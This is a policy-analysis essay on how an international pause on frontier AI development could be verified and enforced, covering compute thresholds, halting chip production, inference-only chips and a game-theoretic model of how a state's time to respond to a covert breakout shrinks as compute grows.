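Governments could lower the legal limit as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel review the limit regularly, and point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval. The panel would use broad capability tests to set the new limit, lowering it when a model matched an earlier standard with less compute. It would leave a wide safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

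This would keep legal developers from gradually approaching dangerous capabilities, as long as the reviewers could see the progress. They would not know about a better method that a covert project had kept secret.

The limit would soon cover ordinary research. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the threshold for MIRI's ban would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years at f = 3, or about two and a half years at f = 6. The draft leaves runs below 10²² FLOP unregulated, so many more universities and small firms would then need monitoring, and some would have reason to object to it or evade it.

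Lowering the legal limit also doesn't help inspectors detect smaller training runs. Once a dangerous run is smaller than what they can detect, governments can still ban it but have no reliable way to find it.

### Slowing the research itself

Limits on research reduce f directly. With the 10,000 floor and f = 3, halving the speed of research adds 2.7 years to the margin in the example, while making detection ten times more sensitive adds 2.1. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that governments may need to restrict algorithmic progress, depending on how capable AI already is. The arithmetic suggests that any pause meant to last a decade would need such restrictions regardless of current capability, since no plausible detection floor makes up for an unrestrained rate of even threefold.

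Compliance is much harder to check, since a new method may exist only as a few lines of code or an idea in somebody's head. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and compute records. The proposal relies on monitoring systems the companies already run, and its supporters think inspectors could check even detailed rules, such as a ban on autonomous AI research or limits on post-training.

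That seems plausible for a company with thousands of employees and a shared code base, but it wouldn't reach a secret government team. The team could still use whatever leaked from the companies, but it would have to make further progress with its own people and chips, which should be slower than drawing on open research from around the world.

The inspections could themselves spread efficient training methods. An inspector who reads an American company's code to check for forbidden research also learns how the company trains its models, and can take that knowledge home. AI Frontiers acknowledges that the arrangement would make companies transparent to auditors from competing nations. A valuable enough method could reduce the number of chips the inspector's government needs for a covert project.

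How much a research ban would reduce f is an open question. Koopmanschap and Barten didn't study it and leave it for future work. Ordinary science offers little guidance, because governments have rarely tried to stop progress across such a broad and commercially valuable field.

### Halting chip production

If governments can't find small clusters, they could halt production of the chips that fill them. The forum post *we need a hardware moratorium now* argues that "it is easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab" (a chip factory). *The Closing Window* (2026) also finds that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

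AI chip production depends on a few companies at several stages. Besides ASML's lithography machines, the chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, and a form of advanced packaging that TSMC dominates. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production if tracking failed, and that no country could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. A secret factory might become possible if much simpler chips became sufficient, but it would still be easier to find than the small clusters it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to detect the clusters first.

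*The Closing Window* warns that the supply chain for AI chips could become more spread out, and mentions a speculative new way of making them without today's massive plants. China's effort to build its own chip supply is a more immediate concern. Fithian says China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad.

A production halt does not change f. It stops the hidden stock of chips from growing and makes existing chips harder to replace as they fail, but the remaining chips can still do more each year as methods improve. An early halt is much better than a late one because each year of production adds chips that somebody could hide.

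A halt on new chips would also reduce the danger at the end of a pause. If companies keep buying chips while they can't train larger models, they build up an overhang, meaning unused potential that allows a sudden jump in capability once restrictions end. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a company can catch up after a pause because its compute kept growing while it waited. A halt would prevent most of this overhang, but it would have a serious drawback: demand for inference would keep rising, and nobody could buy new chips to meet it.

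### The hardwired pause

A proposal from October 2026 is meant to avoid that drawback. More than two dozen researchers, mostly from universities, suggest that factories stop making chips that can train AI and make inference-only chips instead. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain the idea in an op-ed, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint ran in English. They call it a "hardwired pause" and claim that it could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

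Training requires some operations that inference doesn't, and the new chips would restrict these. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that manufacturers could also build chips that run only approved models. Once enough new chips were available, governments would retire the old training-capable ones. Scientists could still use some of the old chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", for research they declare and conduct openly.

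Chips of this kind exist on a small scale. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto company Taalas that has the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fixed into the silicon. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, though independent testers had not published results when AI Central wrote. The model has only 8 billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 such chips.

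A chip with a fixed model is a poor investment when a better model arrives every few months, but it would become a better one if a pause stopped new models from arriving. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, 2025) reports that a design with built-in weights would be about 42 to 80 times as cost-effective as a large H100 cluster, assuming the weights are updated once a year. If chips in production came anywhere near this, companies might replace their old chips willingly. The HC1 also needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so governments could restrict both more tightly without cutting off the supply of inference chips.

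The argument that a pause could last a decade starts with the size of today's training runs. Eichengreen and colleagues say that going significantly beyond models like GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A party that cheated would have to gather those chips and persuade the world that it was using them for something else, such as profitable inference. Fithian adds that chips leave long paper trails, because companies keep records when they make them, sell them or write them off for tax. He also says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Mint argues that since the parties would expect to deal with each other for many years, the losses from a collapsed agreement could outweigh a quick gain from cheating.

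These are good reasons to expect the pause to hold at first, but weaker reasons to expect it to last ten years. If the compute needed for a training run falls threefold each year (f = 3), a run that needs 200,000 H100-equivalents today would need three or four after a decade. At f = 2, it would need about 200. The op-ed makes its estimate conditional on efficiency gains but gives no rate for them. For the pause to last a decade, either research has to slow dramatically or governments have to retire almost every training-capable chip before a small number is enough for such a run.

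The second route depends on a very accurate count of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.12 million of the world's frontier AI chips to China. If we treat each as one H100, a secret training run with 200,000 would take about 18 percent of them, a gap that would be hard to explain. If training became cheap enough to need only 10,000, the run would take less than 1 percent. Tax records that are right 98 percent of the time would be excellent for detecting the larger run but useless for detecting the smaller one, because the missing chips would fall within the records' error rate. Eichengreen and colleagues themselves warn that the pause may fail without a sufficiently comprehensive chip census.

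The transition to the new chips is also dangerous. Factories need time to switch production, and until they have made enough new chips, data centers will keep millions of the old ones running. Governments would have to monitor the old chips with tools that, as Fithian acknowledges, are still under development. If the example's 2.7 years is about right, most of the old chips have to be gone or under reliable control within that time.

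Inference-only chips wouldn't completely stop AI from becoming more capable. The HC1 has memory for adapters, small sets of additional weights that change how a model behaves. A covert project could train a better adapter on a few hidden chips and then run it on a huge legal fleet of inference chips, unless those chips accepted only approved adapters. Inference chips can also run models that do AI research. Millions of cheap ones could give a covert project far more automated researchers than it could run on its own hardware, leaving its few training chips free for experiments.

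## How the time to respond shrinks during a pause

Finding a covert project helps only if there is still time to stop it. During a pause, that time can shrink even if nobody's AI improves, because countries may keep adding chips. A project that starts in the third year can use more computing power than one that started on the first day, so it needs less time to do the same work.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds this effect into a model of two rivals that agree to pause, and calculates when the agreement stops being worth keeping. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, links two questions that people usually discuss separately: how fast a cheat could catch up, and how much monitoring the rivals would pay for. Many of the inputs are guesses or free choices, so the dates below illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra,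 but the main steps are short enough to check by hand.

### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. It measures capability on a scale from 0 (an automated coder) to 1 (AI that outperforms top human experts in every field). The follower improves by doing its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader, a process Gan calls diffusion. The AI Futures Project says much of China's progress, for example, comes from using American algorithms and training on the outputs of American models.

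Diffusion closes a fixed share of the follower's remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower therefore catches up quickly at first and then more slowly, because less is left to copy. It has to cover the last stretch mainly through its own research.

In the simplest version, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the progress from its own research each month, G is the gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the gap reaches zero after

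catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG ÷ a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. At its initial speed, the follower would need G ÷ (a + δG) months to close the gap, which is the leader's "raw" lead. Dividing the first time by the second gives

catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Without diffusion, the ratio is 1 and a six-month lead lasts six months. If u is 3.9, which means diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, the ratio is 2 and the lead lasts twelve months.

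Gan derived that 80 percent from two guesses by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured it. The project guesses that the US leads China by about four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. Gan takes the middle of the first range, six months, and a catch-up time of twelve months, then calculates what share of China's progress must come from diffusion for both to be true. The twelve months is therefore an input to the model. The share varies with the assumed lead, from 94 percent for a four-month lead to 58 percent for an eight-month lead. The full model, in which research accelerates as AI improves, gives a share of 81 percent.

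If both countries pause, the capability gap between them stays the same. But the model assumes that compute quadruples every year and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. After a year of pause, a follower that started cheating could therefore do its own research at twice the original speed. Diffusion doesn't speed up, so catch-up time falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.6. After two years of pause, it falls to 5.7 months.

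An observer who looked only at the two countries' best models would see no change. A rule requiring inspectors to find any violation within ten months would be good enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later the follower could overtake the leader before anyone noticed.

### The payoffs

How much monitoring the countries need depends on how tempting it is to cheat. The model uses the prisoner's dilemma, with a numerical payoff for each outcome.

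| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Baseline payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | T | 3.2 |
| Both cooperate by pausing | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | S | 0.6 |

To get these payoffs, Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for full strategic control. If both pause or both advance, each expects half the control, worth 2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

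Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values for survival and control. A government that feared catastrophe more, or wanted control more, would have different payoffs and could reach a different decision about the same agreement.

The countries choose a monitoring rate, m. This is the average number of times per month that inspectors would find proof of a violation if one were under way. At m = 0.05, they would find proof about once every 20 months. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of at least one within a response window of w months is

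chance of detection in time = 1 − e^(−mw)

If inspectors find the violation in time, the other country restarts its own program, and both get the racing payoff R. The threat to restart is credible because racing (1.0) is better than waiting while the rival wins (0.6). It would not be credible if leaders thought a race so dangerous that they preferred to wait. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, and the accused government would deny true findings.

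### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price both accept

A country that cheats gets T if it escapes detection and R if inspectors catch it in time. Cheating doesn't pay if the average of the two is no better than complying:

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Subtracting R from both sides and dividing by T − R leaves e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R) ÷ (T − R). Taking logarithms gives the monitoring rate needed for deterrence:

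m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w

With the baseline payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause w is 12 months, so inspectors need only 0.032 findings a month. At that rate they would take 31 months on average to find a violation and would catch only 32 percent of cheats in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheat gains 0.7 over complying if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

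At the rate of findings needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. This is a weak safeguard if the danger is superintelligence, since a government might misjudge the odds or want control more than the model assumes. To cut the chance of success to 10 percent, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence.

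The countries would not pay for that much. Monitoring costs each of them 27 × m in the baseline, and neither will spend more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The condition for both to consent is

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ unit cost

The limit is 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Even if the countries paid for that rate from the first day, a breakout would still succeed about 51 percent of the time. At these prices, the agreement can make cheating not worth the risk without making a successful breakout unlikely.

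The cost of 27 covers only resources, not the harm to a country's security from what a rival's inspectors might learn. Suppose this harm were 0.5 for each country, however intense the monitoring. The most monitoring they would accept would then fall to 1.0 ÷ 27, or 0.037 findings a month, only slightly above the 0.032 needed on the first day.

Deterrence sets a minimum for m and consent sets a maximum. The minimum rises as the response window gets shorter, and the two meet at

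critical window = 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

If the window is shorter than this, monitoring enough to deter a breakout costs the countries more than the agreement is worth to them. If the window is longer, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Each country would still do better by racing if it expected the other to race, so the model has a second equilibrium in which both race. Passing the two tests therefore doesn't mean that governments would trust each other enough to begin.

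### When the baseline agreement ends

Gan applies the tests to a planned 36-month pause in which a country can respond the moment it learns of a violation.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
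| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, and cooperating is slightly better than that at month 18 but clearly worse by month 24. The time to respond falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, just over halfway through the planned pause. After that date, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept the inspections required.

The date moves a lot when the assumptions change:

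| Change to the baseline | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |

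Halving the cost of monitoring, perhaps with the help of AI, adds more than a year. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting, because the agreement would need a window longer than the 12 months available on the first day.

The effect of delay is more worrying because the baseline assumes no delay, whereas a real government would have to check the evidence, decide what to do and get its companies training again. Each of the first two months of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. With a delay of more than about five months, the agreement could not start at all, because the catch-up time needed would exceed 12 months. Sanctions, the first response listed in the MIRI draft, could easily take more than five months to have any effect.

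Matched safety research can make cooperation more valuable. Each country commits to the same amount of safety research and lets the other verify it. In the model's simulations, this cuts the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 percent chance of catastrophe used in the payoffs raises C from 2.5 to about 2.6. A breakout is then less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so a shorter window is enough. The benefit remains as long as verifying the safety research raises the unit cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

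The size of that benefit depends on a strong assumption that once one country reaches top-expert AI, the danger from the other country's program also ends. Without this assumption, the simulated chance of catastrophe with a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent. It seems reasonable that shared safety research makes an agreement more attractive, but the extra six and a half months are much less certain.

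A planned end date also offers some protection, because a follower has less to gain from cheating if the leader will restart before the follower could overtake it. In the model, this holds throughout any pause of up to 12 months, even with no monitoring. But a second pause immediately afterwards could last only 8.6 months, and a third about six and a half, because compute would have kept growing. Before each renewal, the countries would also have to confirm that nobody had cheated during the previous pause, since a country that had cheated would start the next one with some of the work already done.

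### Overtaking the leader and still finishing second

In the model, a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the leader's frozen capability level. This definition is questionable. In the baseline, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the leader then restarts as planned, with much more compute, and still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6.

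The follower loses because once it is ahead it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same capability and date. A temporary lead would therefore have to be useful in itself, for instance in a cyberattack or a military confrontation before the leader recovered. Gan points out that if all that matters is who reaches top-expert AI first, a follower this weak cannot break out successfully.

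Cheating by the leader is a more serious problem because the leader doesn't have to catch up first. In the baseline, the follower always has 12 months to respond to such a breakout. But the leader's compute also grows during the pause, so the same amount of progress takes less time later on. If the breakout becomes decisive after a fixed amount of progress, equal to 12 months at full speed at the start of the pause, the follower's time to respond also shrinks, and the last month in which cooperation is possible moves from 18.9 to 12.4.

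### Rivals that are more alike

A follower that relies on copying the leader slows down as the gap closes, because it has less left to copy. This gives the leader more time to respond. A follower that does more of its own research can catch up much sooner, even if it starts the pause just as far behind and advancing just as fast.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Its research speed relative to the leader's | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
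|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 | Never possible |
| 0%, with equal compute | 100% | 4.4 | Never possible |

The baseline may make the follower too weak to represent China. The baseline follower has 13 percent of the leader's research speed, which corresponds to 1.7 percent of its compute because research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute. By the chip count discussed earlier, China has about 6 percent as many frontier AI chips as all other countries combined, so it has a larger percentage of the American total. A follower with 27 percent of the leader's speed has about 7 percent of its compute. On chips alone, the 27 percent case looks closer to reality, and cooperation is possible for only eight months in that case.

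Near-equals can still reach an agreement if monitoring costs half as much as in the baseline. They would then need a window of only 3.4 months, and 4.4 months are available against a follower with the leader's compute. Unequal bargaining positions can also be a problem. If the leader expected to gain 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the baseline date would fall to month 10.8.

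Governments could also lengthen the window by slowing the follower. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better protection against theft, raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Better security would help less if it led the follower to invest more in its own research.

When both countries have the same capability, there is no gap to close, and a cheat is ahead immediately. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. Let Δ be the number of months a secret program would need to gain such a lead if it started on the first day of the pause. For a program that starts d months into the pause, the response window is

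window = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

Research capacity is how fast a country could do research at a fixed level of AI capability, and γ is its monthly growth rate. In the baseline, capacity doubles every year, so γ = ln(2) ÷ 12, or about 0.0578. The term (e^(γΔ) − 1) represents the work needed for a decisive lead. The term e^(−γd) shortens the time that work takes, because a program that starts later begins with more capacity.

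If Δ = 12 and a breakout starts after 12 months, then e^(γΔ) − 1 = 1 and e^(−γd) = 0.5, because capacity doubles over 12 months. The window is then ln(1.5) ÷ 0.0578, or 7.0 months. If the breakout starts after 24 months, the window is ln(1.25) ÷ 0.0578, or 3.9 months. The window falls below the critical 6.89 months for breakouts that start after month 12.4.

How long cooperation remains possible depends heavily on Δ, the length of a decisive lead. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement can't start. If a breakout has to cover the whole path from an automated coder to top-expert AI, which takes 18 months in the model, cooperation is possible until month 22.8. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and it probably depends on what a country plans to do with its lead.

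### What happens if compute stops growing

The date d enters the formula only through e^(−γd), which is 1 divided by the growth in research capacity since the pause began. If the agreement holds capacity constant, this term stays at 1. The expression inside the logarithm is then e^(γΔ), and its logarithm is γΔ. The window therefore stays at Δ, so a country would have as long to respond in the fifth year as on the first day.

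This calculation assumes capacity starts growing again as soon as the breakout begins. If the cheat still couldn't add chips during the breakout, it would need about 17 months instead of 12 in the example. The follower's catch-up time in the unequal case would also stop falling during the pause, because its starting point and research capacity would both stay the same.

The window shrinks because the pause allows compute to grow. The table applies the formula to equal rivals with Δ = 12 and different rates of compute growth, and keeps the critical window at 6.89 months.

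| Yearly growth in compute | Window after 12 months (months) | Window after 24 months (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 7.0 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Threefold | 7.7 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Twofold | 8.9 | 6.5 | 21.9 |
| None | 12.0 | 12.0 | No limit |

The agreement in the AI 2040 scenario allows a lot of growth, although accounts of the limit differ. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a cap of fourfold annual growth in the production of computing hardware. If the installed stock grew at the same rate, its growth would match the first row. Rodriguez and Cox, in an online summary of the scenario, describe a limit of one doubling a year, which matches the third row. Growth at either rate would bring the window below the critical level within two years if the other assumptions held, whereas the scenario's planned pause at top-expert AI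 lasts about five years.

The AI Futures Project proposes to deal with this "dry tinder" through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's chips if the deal breaks down. This would remove the accumulated hardware, but only after somebody had noticed the violation, and destroying the chips would take up some of the time available to respond.

The review treats growth as less of a concern, arguing that researchers will probably know more about controlling AI by the time an agreement fails, which could outweigh the danger of faster development. That knowledge might make the race after a collapse safer, but it wouldn't give a government more time to respond to a secret breakout.

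Halting chip production might not keep the window constant, because better training methods also shorten it. If they cut the compute needed threefold a year, roughly the second row would apply even if nobody made another chip. A halt would still help, because the gains from more chips and better methods multiply. If the chip supply grew fourfold in a year while methods improved threefold, a cheater would have twelve times as much effective compute at the end of it.

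The formula also assumes that a cheat can use its country's entire research program, including all the chips it added legally during the pause. This fits a government that secretly switches its declared data centers back to training, or one that leaves the agreement openly, but not a covert project that has only hidden chips. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* predicts that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, even if it prepared well.

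By the model's square-root rule, a project with one-thirtieth of the compute would work at about 18 percent of full speed. If it couldn't add chips or improve its methods, it would need nearly eight years to make 12 months of full-speed progress. A covert project might need even longer, because the square-root rule is slightly more favorable to small projects than the range used in the scenario's estimate of a decade or more.

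Legal growth in compute would not shorten those eight years unless the project gained access to the new chips. Inspectors most need to prevent a cheater from switching the declared data centers back to training unnoticed, because the time to respond would then fall from years to months. It would also be shorter if the pause had lasted longer.

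## How rising stakes change the incentive to comply

The calculations so far varied how much time a country has to respond but kept its payoffs fixed. More capable AI would change the payoffs too. A state that broke out of the agreement would stand to gain more military and economic power, which would make cheating more tempting. But a race would also look more dangerous, which would give governments more reason to keep the agreement.

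Stakes can rise even if nobody trains a more powerful model, because people find new uses for the permitted ones or an accident frightens leaders.

### A bigger prize and a more dangerous race

Gan's payoff formulas give a rough idea of the size of each effect. Y is the value of survival, Z the value of full strategic control, and p₀, p₁ and p₂ the chances of catastrophe if neither country, one or both develop AI:

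both pause: C = (1 − p₀)(Y + Z ÷ 2) − 0.2

successful breakout: T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − 0.8

both race: R = (1 − p₂)(Y + Z ÷ 2) − 0.8

waiting while the rival breaks out: S = (1 − p₁)Y − 0.2

The critical window is the shortest response window at which both countries would still pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Only the first row of the table below is Gan's own result. The other rows apply the same formulas, with dates interpolated from Gan's catch-up times.

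| Change to the baseline | T | C | R | Critical window (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Z = 4; risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent) | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Control is worth twice as much (Z = 8) | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 8.9 | About 11 |
| Race risk rises to 45 percent | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 5.8 | About 24 |
| Both of these changes | 6.4 | 4.3 | 1.95 | 7.3 | About 17 |
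| Risk of a lone breakout rises to 25 percent | 2.95 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 | About 29 |

When control is worth twice as much, a country that cheats successfully gains 2.1 over complying, up from 0.7. If inspectors catch it in time, it loses 2.1, up from 1.5. Because the reward triples while the penalty rises by only 40 percent, inspectors would have to catch half of all violations in time to deter cheating, up from about a third. Both countries would also pay more for monitoring, but not enough to make up the difference.

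A more dangerous race strengthens the incentive to comply, because it increases both the value of the agreement and the penalty for breaking it. To offset the doubled prize, the perceived risk of a race would have to rise from 40 percent to about 47 percent. But the perceived risk may not rise along with the prize. Leaders may notice the prize early, through profits and battlefield results, and the danger only after something has gone wrong.

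The effect of added risk also depends on what governments fear. Five extra percentage points of risk help the agreement more if they apply to a lone breakout than if they apply only to a race. A government that blames the danger on rivals rushing each other could still think it safe to go ahead alone in secret, while one that doubts anybody can control the result has less reason to. In the baseline, the temptation to cheat disappears once a government puts the risk of a lone breakout at 34 percent, because a successful breakout is then worth no more than complying. With the doubled prize, the threshold is 43 percent.

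### When the threat to race stops working

Greater fear of a race strengthens the agreement only up to a point, because the threat to restart is believable only while racing (R) is better than waiting (S). In the baseline, S is 0.6, and R falls from 1.0 to 0.6 when race risk reaches about 53 percent.

In the model, conditions most favor cooperation when the race risk is just below 53 percent. The critical window has shrunk to about 4.5 months, and cooperation is possible until around month 30. Just above 53 percent, a country that discovers a violation would rather let the cheater win than join such a dangerous race. The cheater knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. A larger prize keeps the threat to restart development credible at higher race risks, because restarting recovers more. With the prize, Z, at 8, the threat works up to a race risk of 72 percent.

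In Gan's scenario, the leading country's threat to restart development is not credible at first. The simulated chance of catastrophe is 2.3 percent if both countries complete the 36-month pause and 80 percent if they race from the start, so the leader would not restart. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Gan finds that cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive. The countries would somehow have to maintain the pause for the first six months without the threat that is supposed to sustain it.

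The agreement also fails in a milder version of the model, where racing carries a 28 percent risk. The threat works from the first day, but the agreement prevents too little harm to justify its inspections. Cooperation ends after 0.1 months at the baseline monitoring cost and after 5.3 months at half that cost. In Gan's model, cooperation therefore holds best when governments consider a race very dangerous but survivable. The exact range depends on invented values, but the conflict between making the agreement valuable and keeping the threat believable does not depend on them.

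### Why the country behind may be harder to persuade

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar trade-off in a model without inspections. Two of the authors are at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down.

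The harm from losing control is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

harm ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × rival's chance of winning − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes all), and B measures how much racing helps. The formula uses the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. In one case that Roussel and colleagues plot, W = 1 and B = 1.5. The formula then implies that two evenly matched states would each pause if losing control were at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If W fell to 0.7, losing control would need to be only 0.8 times as bad.

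If the frontrunner would win 90 percent of the time when both pause or both race, it would match a pause however small the harm. The laggard would match one only if the harm were at least 3.7 times the value of a safe win, because racing against a paused frontrunner raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 percent to 33 percent. If the harm is between about 1.0 and 3.7 times that value, the frontrunner pauses even though the laggard races.

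This model describes cautious development more than a real halt, since a state that pauses can still win. It also assumes that states choose only once, whereas governments could watch each other and change course. But the laggard's problem seems real. It loses something by giving up a small chance of winning, and the safety it gains may come with permanent second place.

Other models reach different conclusions about whether danger is enough to stop a race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, finds that adding accumulating catastrophic risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, because coming second would be worse still. It concludes that voluntary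 pauses probably won't work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This is a good objection to a promise with no enforcement, but a weaker one to an agreement with inspections and a credible response to violations, which lower the expected payoff from cheating.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that states have a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, which is also when war and loss of control are most likely. Katzke and Futerman therefore think states would do better to cooperate. But they also argue that no realistic commitment can change the relative payoffs once a state thinks its survival is at stake.

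### The commitment problem

Two states that prefer an agreement may still be unable to keep one if they expect their relative power to change. The political scientist Robert Powell set out this commitment problem in 2006. A state that expects to grow stronger can promise to share the gains later, but will have little reason to honor the promise once it is stronger, so the other state may prefer to fight while it still can.

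An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Two states divide something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight now, the winner takes everything for both years, but the war destroys a tenth of the value. State A would win with 80 percent probability, so war is worth 0.8 × 180 = 144 to A and 36 to B. A peaceful split of 150 to 50 would be better for both. But suppose A's chance of winning falls to 20 percent next year. B would then need to give A only 18, A's expected gain from fighting at that point (0.2 × 90). Even if A took everything in the first year, it would end up with 118, which is less than 144, so it attacks now. If its chance fell only to 60 percent, waiting would bring A up to 154 and the peace could hold. A attacks because the shift is so large and fast, even though a better deal exists throughout.

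A pause may not solve this problem even if it freezes the visible capability gap, because the hidden capacity to break out of the agreement still grows with compute. In a contrast with Powell, Gan notes that power can shift while the visible gap stays the same.

A laggard's bigger difficulty is that the leader will probably restart first and finish first after the pause, so complying helps preserve the leader's advantage. The leader can promise to share control, but the laggard could no longer enforce that promise when it came due. Gan's results are very sensitive to the share of control the leader expects from an open race. If the leader expects 60 percent instead of half, cooperation is possible only until month 2.9. If it expects 45 percent, cooperation is possible until month 25.7, because the laggard then has more to gain from the agreement. Advances that make a head start more valuable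 would raise the leader's expected share.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might credibly commit not to use a decisive advantage to trample its adversaries. This looks difficult if the adversaries are confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it. It looks more feasible if they are unsure, because reassurance then only has to keep their concern below the level at which they would start a preventive conflict. Reassurance should therefore begin early, before capability gains remove their uncertainty.

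The shift in power may also be smaller than many people expect. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that very capable AI would not let a state safely conquer or disarm a nuclear power. A surprise attack would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher, and nobody could test it beforehand. Missile defenses would face decoys, unpredictable flight paths and bombs that arrive by other routes. If Fearon is right, Z is lower against a nuclear rival, which reduces the temptation to break out.

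This would help only if leaders believed it. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the same collection, argues that expectations about AI matter more for stability than the facts. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons could still attack. A mistaken expectation could also make a government less worried about falling behind. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop the technology first if China expected to copy it and use it better.

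### Leaving openly and staying outside

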